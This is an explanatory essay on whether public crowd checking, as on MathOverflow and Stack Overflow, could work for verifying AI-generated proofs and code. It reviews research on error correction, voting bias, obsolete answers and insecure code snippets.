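# Can crowd checking on expert question-and-answer sites serve as a model for verifying AI-generated technical claims?

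## How a crowd checks an answer, and what changes when the author is an AI

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's technical questions. MathOverflow is the equivalent for research mathematicians. Both belong to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that share software and most of their rules. Answers appear without prior approval, and readers then check them in public by trying them out, objecting to them, voting on them and rewriting them.

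AI systems now produce proofs and code faster than specialists can read them, and some mathematicians want a crowd of this kind to do the checking. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) presented an open site where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually certify AI-generated proofs. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI laboratories, favours repositories that let readers comment on AI-generated mathematics. Whether crowd checking can work for AI output depends a good deal on why it sometimes works for answers that people write.

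A checker is any person or system that examines a finished answer for errors. An answer is crowd-checkable if many readers can test it themselves with much less effort than it took to produce. This is close to what Martin and Pease (2013) meant by "readily checked by other users" in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*

### From question to accepted answer

Suppose a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order. Someone answers with `list(set(items))`. A reader runs it on `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, gets `[1, 2, 3]` instead of `[3, 1, 2]`, and leaves a comment. The author changes the code to `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which keeps the order. Another reader points out that the new code crashes when the items are themselves lists, and the author adds a sentence about that case. This is the correction loop, in which people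 post an answer, read it, object to it, repair it or vote it down, and read it again.

What each person may do depends on reputation, the points that a site awards for well-received contributions. Meta Stack Exchange, where users of the network discuss its workings, gives these thresholds for an established site:

| Action | Reputation needed |
|---|---|
| Ask, answer, or suggest an edit | None (10 to answer a "protected" question) |
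| Vote up; flag a post for attention | 15 |
| Comment on anyone's post | 50 |
| Vote down | 125 |
| Edit other people's posts without review | 2,000 |
| Vote to close or reopen a question | 3,000 |
| See deleted posts | 10,000 |
| Vote to delete answers with a negative score | 20,000 |

Stack Overflow has since relaxed its requirements for newcomers. It opened commenting to every registered user in *A new look for comments* (2025), and the following month Stack Overflow (2025) described "free votes" for newcomers who have not yet reached the voting thresholds. The company explained in *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) that the restrictions had once been a practical defence against spam and bad actors, but now kept willing newcomers from contributing. The change adds potential checkers but weakens the filter on who can take part. That filter was always rough, since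 someone who earned every point on web design can vote on an answer about cryptography.

People below the editing threshold can still propose an edit. Ninefingers explains in *A guide to moderating PMSE as a member of the community* that the proposal goes into a queue where more experienced users review it. Once they approve it, the new text replaces the old, and a public revision history keeps the earlier versions.

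According to Meta Stack Exchange, only the asker can accept an answer, and they may accept one at a time and change their choice at any point. The answerer gains 15 points and the asker gains 2. The accepted answer moves to the top of the page on most sites, though not on Stack Overflow. Askers are supposed to pick the answer that helped them most personally, which is a different test from correctness. Because questions with an accepted answer tend to attract less further attention, according to the same guidance, acceptance can slow further checking.

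Deletion is the last resort. An author can usually withdraw an answer, users with 20,000 points can vote to remove one that readers have scored below zero, and moderators elected by members can remove posts outright. A deleted answer is hidden from nearly everyone, so most later readers can't learn from its mistake.

### Finding, repairing and signalling

The loop does three separate jobs: somebody finds the error, somebody repairs the answer, and the page shows later readers which answer to trust. In the Python example all three happened within one answer, but they don't always happen together. A commenter may find the fault in an answer whose author left the site years ago, so the broken line stays. Or a newcomer may post a correct answer at the bottom of the page while the old one keeps the votes it collected over a decade.

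Finding an error and repairing it also call for different knowledge. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) retells an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Euler conjectured that in any polyhedron the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Finding this fault takes only counting, but repairing it takes a judgement about what the conjecture was for. One may abandon the conjecture, list the frame as an exception, or tighten the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude the frame.

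The signals to later readers are the hardest to interpret, because a vote doesn't show why it was cast. A user of another question-and-answer network, writing in Codidact's *Accepted Answer?*, listed three reasons for voting an answer up: the voter tried it and it worked, the voter is an expert and agrees, or the voter has heard it before and assumes it is right. All three add one to the score, though only the first two involve any checking.

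### How journals do it

A mathematics journal checks a paper before publishing it. An editor picks a few referees for their knowledge of the subject, and they read the paper, usually in confidence. The author revises it, and the editor decides whether to publish. Later readers see the finished paper but not the referees' objections.

Each arrangement has a weakness that the other lacks. A journal's readers at least know that somebody qualified agreed to read the paper, whereas a Stack Exchange answer with no comments may have satisfied fifty careful readers or had none. But the journal's readers must rely on the judgement of two or three people whose reservations they cannot see. Refereeing is also slow, and Martin and Pease mention its reputation as a bottleneck for research.

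Public scrutiny can also work faster than journal review. In the summer of 2010 a paper appeared with a plausible-looking proof that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems that they cannot quickly solve. Specialists found flaws in the argument through discussions on blogs, chiefly the computer scientist Richard Lipton's, and the paper's author withdrew it. That crowd was small, expert and highly motivated by the problem's fame, and few claims attract one like it.

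Mathematicians who have considered AI output tend to want both peer review and community scrutiny. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, call for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues. In their view, press releases and blog posts cannot replace either kind of check. PhysicsOverflow, a site for physicists, already combines a forum like MathOverflow with a system for community review of papers.

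### What the loop relies on

Volunteers check what they can check quickly. Suppose an answer on a mathematics site states that φ(mn) = φ(m)φ(n) for all positive whole numbers m and n, where φ(n) counts the numbers from 1 to n that have no factor in common with n except 1. A reader can refute this in half a minute by trying m = n = 2, which gives φ(4) = 2 on the left side and 1 × 1 = 1 on the right. (The claim is true if m and n have no common factor above 1.) A reader who tried 3 and 4 instead would have found 4 on both sides and might have upvoted the answer, although no number of successful examples proves a general claim. A forty-page proof may have no such shortcut, and a thorough check can take as long as writing the proof did.

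More checkers help only if they err independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error. If their lapses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of k checkers notices it is 1 − 0.7^k, or 83% for five. But suppose a code snippet finds "the same time tomorrow" by adding 24 hours. Five colleagues in Lagos run it, and it works for all of them on every day of the year because Nigeria does not change its clocks. A reader in Berlin runs it the day before the clocks go forward in March and gets a time that is an hour off. The Lagos group has a shared blind spot, an error that all checkers of a certain kind miss, however many of them look.

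An objection also has to stay where the next reader will see it. Suppose a popular answer recommends a command that clears a program's cache, and a comment warns that it also wipes the user's saved settings. If the comment is deleted, the next reader sees a high score and runs the command. Stack Exchange allows such deletions by design. Meta Stack Exchange describes comments as "disposable". They have no public revision history, and authors and moderators can delete them without warning. In Stack Exchange's *Who is deleting my comments*, a moderator explains that he routinely deletes comments, mostly without any flag from a user, so that people can get to the answer without first reading a long exchange. He quotes the network's founder, Jeff Atwood, who advised people to put anything they want to last in an answer. So a warning is reasonably safe only after somebody has edited it into the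 answer or posted a rival answer that includes it.

Finally, authors take more care when they have something to lose. A group theorist who posts a false lemma under her own name may meet the person who refuted it at a conference the following month, while someone posting from a new, anonymous account risks only a few points. Martin and Pease stress this side of MathOverflow, which encourages real names and where many users deal with one another professionally outside the site. Having something at stake leads authors to remove errors before posting that readers would otherwise have to find.

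### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves.

If 40 of 100 answers are correct and a checker approves 30, including 24 of the correct ones, the checker's precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%. A reader who relies on the approvals will be wrong one time in five and will miss 16 correct answers.

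Precision depends on the share of submitted answers that are correct, as well as on the checker. This checker approves 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones (6 of the 60). If only 10 of the 100 answers were correct, the same checker would approve 6 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 80% to 40%. If 90 were correct, it would approve 54 correct answers and 1 wrong one, and precision would be 98%. A check that works well on careful experts' answers may therefore fail when most submissions are hasty, and a mediocre check may look excellent when the author is very strong.

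### When the author is an AI

The most immediate change is that each answer gets fewer checks. According to a note at the top of Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026), an essay on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, papers now take little effort to produce but still take a lot of effort to referee. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Open sites face the same problem. If the members of a site make 200 careful checks a week and 50 answers arrive, each answer gets four checks, and at the 30% rate above, an error has a 76% chance of being found. If 400 answers arrive, half of them get one check and the rest get none, and the average chance falls to 15%.

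Part of the crowd's new work is checking that authors used to do themselves. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* restates the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it and answer for it, and notes that people can now get arguments from an AI that they can neither understand nor verify. Trombetti says openly that he submitted AI-generated solutions to open problems in group theory to his own forum without having checked every detail, partly to see what readers would find. The experiment is reasonable when everybody knows its terms. But a person who cannot follow a proof can only answer an objection by passing it back to the model, so the process loses the author both as the first checker and as the person who usually repairs the proof.

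Readers may also know less than the author. On MathOverflow, the person who objects is often as expert as the person who answered, but the reader available to check an AI answer may be a student or a specialist in a neighbouring field. Such readers can still run code, try small cases and look up references. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) worries about a different kind of mistake, in which an extra hypothesis slips in or the argument invokes a theorem in a setting where it does not apply. In his experience, a model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, polished prose makes it harder to notice, and finding it takes real expertise.

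When an author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step, so readers don't have to check the logic. As Idrissi notes, a person who understands the subject still has to check statement fidelity, meaning whether the formally proved statement is the one people meant.

An obvious remedy for a shortage of human readers is to have AI systems check the answers, but the checker may then be the same model as the author or one with similar training. Suppose that all the checkers miss the same fifth of a model's errors, and that each checker independently has a 30% chance of noticing any other error. The chance that at least one of k checkers finds a given error is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.7^k), which is 67% for five checkers and cannot exceed 80% however many are added. The one-fifth figure is invented, and nobody could estimate the real share from the checkers'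 verdicts alone, because the checkers unanimously approve both correct answers and the errors they all miss.

Idrissi works with this limit in mind. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. Their objections often save him time, and the similarity between the models matters less here because a reader can test an objection directly, and a counterexample refutes a claim whichever system found it.

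## MathOverflow: research mathematicians correcting one another

MathOverflow opened in September 2009 for questions that come up in mathematical research. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011), a question should be specific, answerable and at research level, but not so hard that it amounts to a research programme. For example, someone might need one lemma for a longer proof and suspect that a colleague somewhere already knows it. Because the site has so many expert readers, public checking is about as likely to work there as anywhere.

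Martin and Pease looked at group theory to see what such a crowd does. A group is, roughly, the set of symmetries of an object. The subject is one of the busiest on MathOverflow, where about 2,000 questions had the "group theory" tag by March 2013.

### What Martin and Pease counted

They took 100 questions from July 2010 and April 2011 and sorted them by what the asker wanted. They started with a few categories, added a new one whenever a question fitted none of them, and later merged related ones.

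| Type of question | Share | What the asker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 36% | Whether, or under what conditions, a statement is true |
| What is this? | 28% | What people know about some object or phenomenon |
| Example | 14% | An object with particular properties |
| Formula | 5% | An explicit formula or a way to compute something |
| Different proof | 5% | An alternative to a known proof |
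| Reference | 4% | Where to find a result that is probably in the literature |
| Perplexed | 3% | Help with a difficulty, such as two sources that seem to conflict |
| Motivation | 3% | Why something is true or interesting |
| Other | 2% | (Closed by moderators as duplicates, out of scope and so on) |

They looked only for broad patterns in the replies. They counted 90% of the questions as successful because the asker had marked a response as an answer. The response reasonably answered the original question in 78% of cases and helped only in part in another 12%. They found that 56% of responses cited the literature and 34% gave explicit examples of groups.

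In 37% of the sample, someone made an error, the author or another participant spotted it, and the participants politely acknowledged and corrected it. This figure excludes conjectures that a reply refuted, since a wrong guess in a question is not a mistake in an answer. People often invited correction with phrases such as "I may be wrong but...", and serious disagreement was rare.

### Why the answers are easy to check

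Martin and Pease argue that MathOverflow succeeds because people mostly share what they already know, in a form that others can easily check. A typical reply is a few facts or a short chain of inferences rather than a full proof.

Suppose someone asks whether a group must be commutative (the order in which you combine two elements never matters) if every smaller group inside it is commutative. Someone who knows the subject replies that it need not be, and gives the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle as a counterexample. The smaller groups inside it have at most three elements, and all groups that small are commutative. But rotating the triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. A reader can confirm this with a cardboard triangle, without knowing how the respondent thought of the example.

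Citations work in a similar way when the cited page contains the claim. But some replies in the sample relied on consequences that the cited paper did not state and that were straightforward "at least to experts". A reader then has to supply the missing steps, and cannot just run the answer as a programmer runs code. The discussions assumed background knowledge at perhaps the level of a PhD in group theory, so few people could have "readily checked" the answers. Martin and Pease also judged how easy the answers were to check from their form, without timing anyone or counting how many readers had tried.

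Later work suggests that MathOverflow users do more than share known facts. Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut, in *Collaborative Problem Solving*, examined 150 randomly chosen MathOverflow threads after excluding requests for known information. Somebody critiqued an answer in 45.3% of them, and somebody revised one in 42.7%. In 22%, a contributor extended earlier answers with substantial new material. A critique could be a request for clarification, so the 45.3% is not an error rate, but criticism was common on questions that required more than looking something up.

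The median thread had four contributors and about 300 views. Nobody knows how many of the silent readers checked anything.

Tausczik and colleagues also tracked the score of the best answer to each question hour by hour. A revision was associated with an immediate gain of about half a point. A critique had no detectable effect at first but was associated with a gain of 0.08 points in the third hour. This delay is consistent with objections helping mainly by prompting someone to repair the answer. However, all these contributions together explained only 3.3% of the variation in score changes, and scores measure approval rather than correctness.

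Corrections also vary in how complete they are. One graduate student told the researchers that someone had pointed out his mistaken assumptions about a theorem. He removed the false statement by making his answer less specific, but did not work out the correct details.

### A correction in two and a half hours

In their companion paper, Martin and Pease reproduce part of a thread that they call typical. The question was about chains of subgroups, which are sequences of groups inside a larger group, each contained in the next. At 19:14 on 21 April 2011, Derek Holt answered that arbitrarily long chains of the desired type exist inside the groups PSL(2, *p*), where *p* is prime.

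He built his chain from dihedral groups. The dihedral group of order 2*n* consists of the *n* rotations and *n* reflections of a regular *n*-sided polygon. Holt's recipe was to choose *p* so that

(*p* − 1)/2 = *q*^*N* × *r*, where *q* is an odd prime and *r* > 2,

and to let *H*₀, *H*₁, …, *H*_*N* be dihedral groups of orders 2*r*, 2*qr*, …, 2*q*^*N* *r*.

At 19:55, 41 minutes after Holt posted his answer, Jack Schmidt asked in a comment why *q* had to be odd. He suggested that *q* = 2 would also work if *r* were large enough to keep *H*₀ out of certain small subgroups. Holt agreed at 21:47 that *q* need not be odd.

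The change makes the result stronger. For *p* = 113, (*p* − 1)/2 is 56, or 2³ × 7. Taking *q* = 2 gives four dihedral groups, of orders 14, 28, 56 and 112, while the only odd choice, *q* = 7, gives two, of orders 16 and 112.

The problem so far made Holt's answer needlessly restrictive, not false, but his other condition, *r* > 2, is too weak. Schmidt's comment indicates that *r* was meant to ensure that every subgroup containing *H*₀, except the whole group, lies inside the largest dihedral group, *H*_*N*. If *p* = 31, then (*p* − 1)/2 = 15 = 5 × 3, so *q* = 5 and *r* = 3 satisfy Holt's conditions, and the chain has dihedral groups of orders 6 and 30. But the group of order 6 also lies inside a subgroup of order 24. That subgroup cannot lie inside the group of order 30, because a subgroup's order must divide the order of the group. Schmidt's suggestion of a larger *r* avoids the problem,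 and Holt's main claim about long chains still holds. However, Holt's reply mentioned only *q*.

When Martin and Pease printed the answer two years later, it still had both original conditions, with Schmidt's correction in a comment underneath. Anyone who copied the recipe without reading the comments would have copied the error. A count of acknowledged errors would include the point about *q* but could easily miss the one about *r*.

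At 23:39 William DeMeo thanked everyone and wrote that he would take Holt's word for it for now and convince himself later. A thank-you like this is weak evidence that anyone has finished checking.

Harder questions can take longer and need more people. In *Is the theory of categories decidable?*, the user aorq asked whether a computer could settle every statement in a certain branch of abstract mathematics. As Tausczik and colleagues describe the thread, Joel David Hamkins found the question ambiguous and answered two versions of it. François Dorais then stated precisely what he took the question to mean. When Hamkins tried to connect Dorais's version to part of his earlier answer, Dorais replied that he didn't think it was that easy.

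For a few hours it was unclear whether Hamkins's first answer was sufficient. He and Dorais eventually posted equivalent solutions to the general problem at the same time. A day later Bjorn Poonen, who knew more about the relevant area, solved the specific case they had left open.

Nine people contributed to this thread. The main problem with the first answer was that it might have addressed the wrong question, much like a failure of statement fidelity in a formal proof. The repair left a fuller record than Holt's did, because the later answers appear separately on the page and the revision history keeps five versions of the question.

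### Errors that nobody noticed

Martin and Pease's 37% figure is a count of discussions of error, and they add in a footnote that they have "no idea how many actual errors there are". If 40 of the 100 discussions contained an error, participants would have caught one in nearly all of those 40, but if 74 did, they would have caught one in only half. The published figures fit either case, so the study shows that correction happens often but not how reliable it is.

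To find out, specialists would have to recheck a random sample of answers, including those that drew no objection. *CrowdMath* (2026) comes closer to providing the necessary data, though for a different forum. It is a dataset of discussions from a programme in which participants work on unsolved problems with mentors. It separately labels posts that contain errors and posts that identify them, so one could in principle count the errors that nobody in the discussion pointed out.

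Group theory may also be unusually favourable ground. It has mature software for computing with groups and extensive online data, so people can test many examples by machine. One of the two researchers, Martin, is a group theorist, which helps in judging the answers, but the study gives no figure for how closely the coders agreed. Across the whole site in its first year, 16.3% of questions had no answer at all. (Researchers have since used unsolved MathOverflow questions to test AI systems.)

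The study's most important limit as a guide to checking AI-generated proofs is the kind of mathematics it sampled. Martin and Pease saw little formation of new concepts and definitions, which is unsurprising given the site's remit, and a preliminary look at other technical areas of the site suggested the same. Readers can't check a new theory against memory or a textbook, as they can a familiar fact. The study's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the same readers would handle a long proof built on new definitions.

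An unnoticed error can also spread beyond the site. Tausczik found in *Citation and Attribution in Open Science* that some authors of mathematics papers treat MathOverflow posts as a legitimate scholarly source.

### Reputations and real names

Readers who can't check an answer may look at who wrote it. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2011), in *Predicting the Perceived Quality of Online Mathematics Contributions from Users' Reputations*, compared contributors' offline and online reputations with the votes on 953 questions and 1,213 answers posted over one month in 2010. They measured offline reputation by the number of papers a person had published in mathematics journals, and online reputation mainly by MathOverflow points.

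The two were only moderately related, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Each predicted votes independently of the other, and they mattered equally for answers. Combined with two weaker measures (how confidently the author wrote and how well connected the author was on the site), all four measures explained about 40% of the variation in votes on questions but only 7% on answers.

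The low figure for answers is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that voters were not simply following famous names. It may also reflect who answers. The median answerer had 233 points and the median asker 11, so much of the sorting by reputation had happened before anybody voted. And since voters could see the author's name and points, the study could not show whether users with more points wrote better answers or voters treated them more generously.

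Users who post under their real names put their reputations at risk. About half of all users gave their real names in the 2011 study. *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2012) reports a share of 81.7% in a survey of 401 people, but its sample overrepresents frequent contributors. One respondent hoped a potential employer would see that he had interesting things to say. Another thought his research interests would identify him even without a name.

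Criticism does not seem to drive such people away, though downvotes might. Tausczik and Pennebaker found that users whose first answer received a downvote had about half the odds of answering again, after controlling for other feedback. Among answers that drew comments, those that met more disagreement were followed by slightly more answers from the same user. They suggest that contributors value being taken seriously, even by a reader who finds fault. These findings are correlations, and the program used to measure disagreement did so crudely, by counting words such as "no" and "not".

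Using real names may plausibly affect accuracy, but none of these studies compared error rates under real names and pseudonyms. A respected name can also reduce checking, as when DeMeo took Holt's word for the chains.

### The rule on AI-generated mathematics

MathOverflow does not let people submit AI-generated mathematics for its users to check. As of October 2025, under the policy on its help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, a post whose mathematical content appears to come from AI is likely to be deleted, and its author loses any reputation earned from it. People who repeatedly post such content can be warned or suspended. People may use AI to translate or polish their writing if they disclose it, but the mathematics must come from human sources.

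One stated reason is that AI output can look plausible while being completely wrong, and that AI "currently" cannot answer typical MathOverflow questions with any consistency. The second claim is now out of date. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford researcher Goldberg (2026) reports that since the end of July 2026, AI has sometimes solved difficult research problems from a single prompt, including some that she had tried and failed to solve.

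The policy's other reasons hold however good the models become. Askers expect an answer that a person has written and vetted, and they probably have access to the same AI tools as the people answering. The policy also asks people to post only mathematics they could provide themselves. An author who meets that standard can answer readers' questions about the argument, such as why *q* has to be odd. MathOverflow has some of the best-qualified volunteer checkers in mathematics, but because of the policy, the site has produced almost no open record of how well they check AI-generated answers.

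## Stack Overflow: what votes and accepted answers miss

Stack Overflow readers can usually test an answer by pasting it into a program and running it, which takes a few minutes and little expertise, whereas MathOverflow readers have to reason through an answer. Stack Overflow also has a very large crowd. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reports about 24 million questions, 35.8 million answers and more than 91 million comments on the site. If quick, easy tests and many readers were enough, few errors should remain. Several groups of researchers have looked for remaining errors, mostly in answers from before the site banned AI-generated ones and activity fell.

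### What a test run shows

A successful run shows that the code did what the reader wanted on one input, on one machine, on that day. Code that takes the first name from a list crashes if the list is empty, a case the reader may never have tried. Code that opens a file and never closes it does no harm in a single run, but a web server that runs the same lines for every visitor eventually reaches the limit on open files and fails. A library call that works today may stop working after the library's next release.

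Security faults are harder to notice, because insecure code often runs more smoothly than secure code. When a banking app opens an encrypted connection, the bank's server presents a certificate, and the app checks that a recognised authority issued it for that bank. If the check fails, the app stops with an error. A developer who sees this error may find a Stack Overflow answer that replaces the check with code that accepts every certificate. The app then connects without an error, but somebody who controls a café's Wi-Fi can present their own certificate and read the traffic. The faulty code passes the developer's test, and a thousand other developers who ran the same test would miss the fault too.

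### Misused programming interfaces

A software library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers to programs. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Tianyi Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) measured how often Stack Overflow posts misuse Java APIs. Their tool, ExampleCheck, extracted common patterns of use, such as closing a file after opening it, from more than 380,000 Java projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts against these patterns.

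A study of code examples on Stack Overflow found potential API misuse in 31% of the posts it checked, and accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest. Some posts left out a step or put the steps in the wrong order, some lacked the code that handles a failure, and some checked the wrong condition before a call. These faults can crash a program or leave files and memory tied up. The 31% is not an error rate, because unusual code can be correct and an answerer may leave out error handling to keep an example short. Still, a reader who copies a shortened example has to know what is missing.

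Language models, like human authors, can write code that runs but isn't right. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) reports widespread API misuse in code from the language models of that time, even when the code ran and did what the user intended.

### Answers that are out of date

Haoxiang Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since those might be about old software, which left 52,177 answers. They checked a random sample of 669 by hand and found that 167 were false positives, so they kept sampling until they had 669 answers that were obsolete.

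The crowd often noticed quickly. In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already out of date when its author posted it. In one thread, a user recommended a C# class called `SoapFormatter`. Three minutes later, a commenter wrote that it was obsolete, recommended `BinaryFormatter` instead and linked to a reference. (Microsoft has since retired `BinaryFormatter` too, because it is unsafe.)

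Users with no earlier part in the thread made 38.2% of the observations, more than the answer's author (24.3%) or the asker (20.5%). Most commenters supported their objections with evidence such as a version number or a link, and askers were the most likely to report an error from running the code.

Of the obsolete answers the researchers checked by hand, 63.8% still worked for people with old software, and the rest were invalid. The researchers found no case in which an asker moved the acceptance mark to a different answer after someone commented that the accepted one was obsolete.

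Every answer in this sample had a comment about its age, so the study cannot show how many obsolete answers went unnoticed. Its count of answers that mention outdated internet standards gives a hint. These standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and newer RFCs replace older ones. The study found 10,793 Stack Overflow answers that mentioned an RFC that had since been replaced, and only 611 of them had an update pointing to the new version.

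### Insecure code in Android apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced insecure code from the site into finished software. The researchers collected 4,019 security-related snippets from Android questions and answers. Reviewers labelled 1,360 snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and the researchers used those labels to train a classifier for the rest. In a test on 272 snippets, the classifier identified 65 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged 7 secure ones. It classified 1,161 snippets as insecure, about 30% of the distinct ones.

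The researchers then searched for matching code in 1,305,820 free Android apps. Of these, 15.4% contained a security-related snippet and 15% (196,403 apps) contained an insecure one, including 4,243 finance apps.

A single snippet, which accepts any certificate as in the banking example, accounted for 180,388 of the affected apps, and all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. Most of the insecure certificate code matched snippets in questions, which people often post because something is wrong with them. Only 22,040 apps contained insecure code of this type that matched an answer, so this result should not be read as a failure of the site's answers. The developers may also have taken the code from somewhere else, such as a tutorial or another library. The study does show that public warnings did not stop the code from spreading, since the most common snippet had comments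 warning against it.

### Do insecure answers get fewer votes?

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers who can't judge the security of Java answers can rely on voters to do it. They extracted 25,855 code snippets that seemed to use security functions, kept the 8,690 that had near-copies elsewhere on the site, and labelled each by hand. This gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

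The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but the difference was not significant in a test that compares the ranking of the scores instead of their averages (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the average. Among the Android snippets of the 2017 study, secure answers had a slightly higher average score, 4.8 against 4.4. Together, the two studies suggest that an answer's score is almost no guide to whether its code is secure.

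Acceptance was no better a guide to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 297 were secure, so acceptance as a security check has a precision of 55%. That is the same as the share of secure answers in the whole sample, so a reader who picked an answer at random would have done just as well. Its recall is 38%, since 297 of the 785 secure answers were accepted. Reputation helped a little. Among answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure, compared with 45% overall.

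The researchers suggest that developers under time pressure vote for a short snippet that makes the error go away, while the secure solution takes more code and more understanding. This explanation fits the banking example. Seventy percent of the answers about encrypted connections were insecure, compared with only 6% of those about public-key encryption, where getting the program running may not depend on a careless shortcut.

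The sample may exaggerate the problem because it includes only code that appears more than once on the site, and because old answers were judged by later standards. Some of the insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used methods that experts did not know were broken until 2011 or 2012. The people who wrote them could not have done much better at the time, but the code is still unsafe to copy now.

### How early votes shape later ones

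Votes would be a weak test of security even if every voter judged alone, and voters can also see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured the effect of seeing earlier votes in a randomised experiment on a news site where users rate one another's comments. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some new comments received an artificial up-vote, some an artificial down-vote, and the rest neither. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the artificial votes and not from the quality of the comments.

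The artificial up-vote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, so the effect of an undeserved early up-vote can keep growing. Down-votes had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct them.

A score is less informative when voters follow earlier votes. Suppose that voters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. An independent up-vote then doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If a reader starts at even odds, five independent up-votes raise the probability to about 97%. But if the last four voters just follow the first, the five votes contain only one judgement, and the probability is about 67%. The page shows a score of 5 in both cases. Real voters fall somewhere between these extremes.

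Programmers can run an answer to test it, so early votes may sway them less than they sway people judging news comments, which is mostly a matter of taste. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, looked for this effect in the logs of Stack Exchange sites. Good answers attract votes both early and late, so early and late votes would be correlated even if no voter followed another. To account for this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes an answer's early votes, for example, without otherwise affecting its later ones. They found that ordinary regression overstates the influence of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understates the effect of an answer's initial position on the page by a factor of up to 1.9.

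Voters on these sites therefore seem to follow earlier votes, but less than a simple analysis would suggest, and an answer's position on the page matters more. The two effects are linked because the sites sort answers by score by default, so an early vote can move an answer to where more people will read it. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) tested the effect of position with paid participants, who chose answers on an imitation Stack Exchange page. When an answer was moved up even slightly, the probability that they chose it was up to 30% higher than in a random order.

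The acceptance mark also influences voters. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an analysis of five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that once the mark was visible, votes depended more on which answer the asker had chosen. A high score on an accepted answer may therefore partly reflect the asker's opinion rather than independently confirm it.

It may be possible to correct for some of this. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, modelled the probability that a vote is positive as

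sigmoid(*q* + *λR* + *νL* + *β*/(1 + *D*)),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Here *q* is the answer's quality, *R* the share of positive votes so far, *L* the answer's relative length and *D* its rank on the page. The other letters are weights that the researchers estimated from the order in which votes arrived. They could then ask how people would have voted if every answer had had the same rank and the same earlier votes. The resulting rankings agreed better than the sites' own with an AI model's assessment of quality. But *q* is still an estimate of what voters think of an answer, and no such adjustment can recover a security fault that none of them noticed.

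### How often a comment leads to a repair

Defenders of the site can fairly say that voting is only one way it corrects errors. People also comment, edit and post better answers, and careful readers look at all of these. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* (2019) describes a comment that exposed a flaw in an accepted answer and had a score of 1,135, while the answer had 376. The same study found that most comments were informative, but people rarely worked them into the answer.

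Authors who are still around can fix a post very quickly. *SOTorrent* (Baltes et al., 2018) found that when a comment and an edit fell on the same day, they were typically 18 minutes apart. In a sample of 50 posts with a comment close to an edit, the comment and edit were clearly related in 34. Other errors go unnoticed for much longer. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) describes an answer from August 2014 whose bug nobody found until July 2015, when a comment led to a correction.

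Editing is common. *Do Stack Overflow Answer Edits Occur Beyond Java?* (2026) reports that 41.25% of 840,132 accepted Python answers had at least one edit, and that the code changed in 19.44%. But not every code change fixes a problem. Jallow and Bugiel examined 331 posts whose security-related code had changed between 2016 and 2023, and classed 256 of the changes as cosmetic.

The share of faults that people repair depends heavily on which faults one counts:

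| Starting point | Outcome | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment asks for a correction or more detail | Somebody addressed it within a year | 63.5% | Sheikhaei and colleagues |
| A comment calls an answer obsolete | Somebody updated the answer | 20.5% | Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues |
| A scanner finds a weakness in C or C++ code | Somebody revised the code in any way | 19.4% | Jallow and Bugiel |
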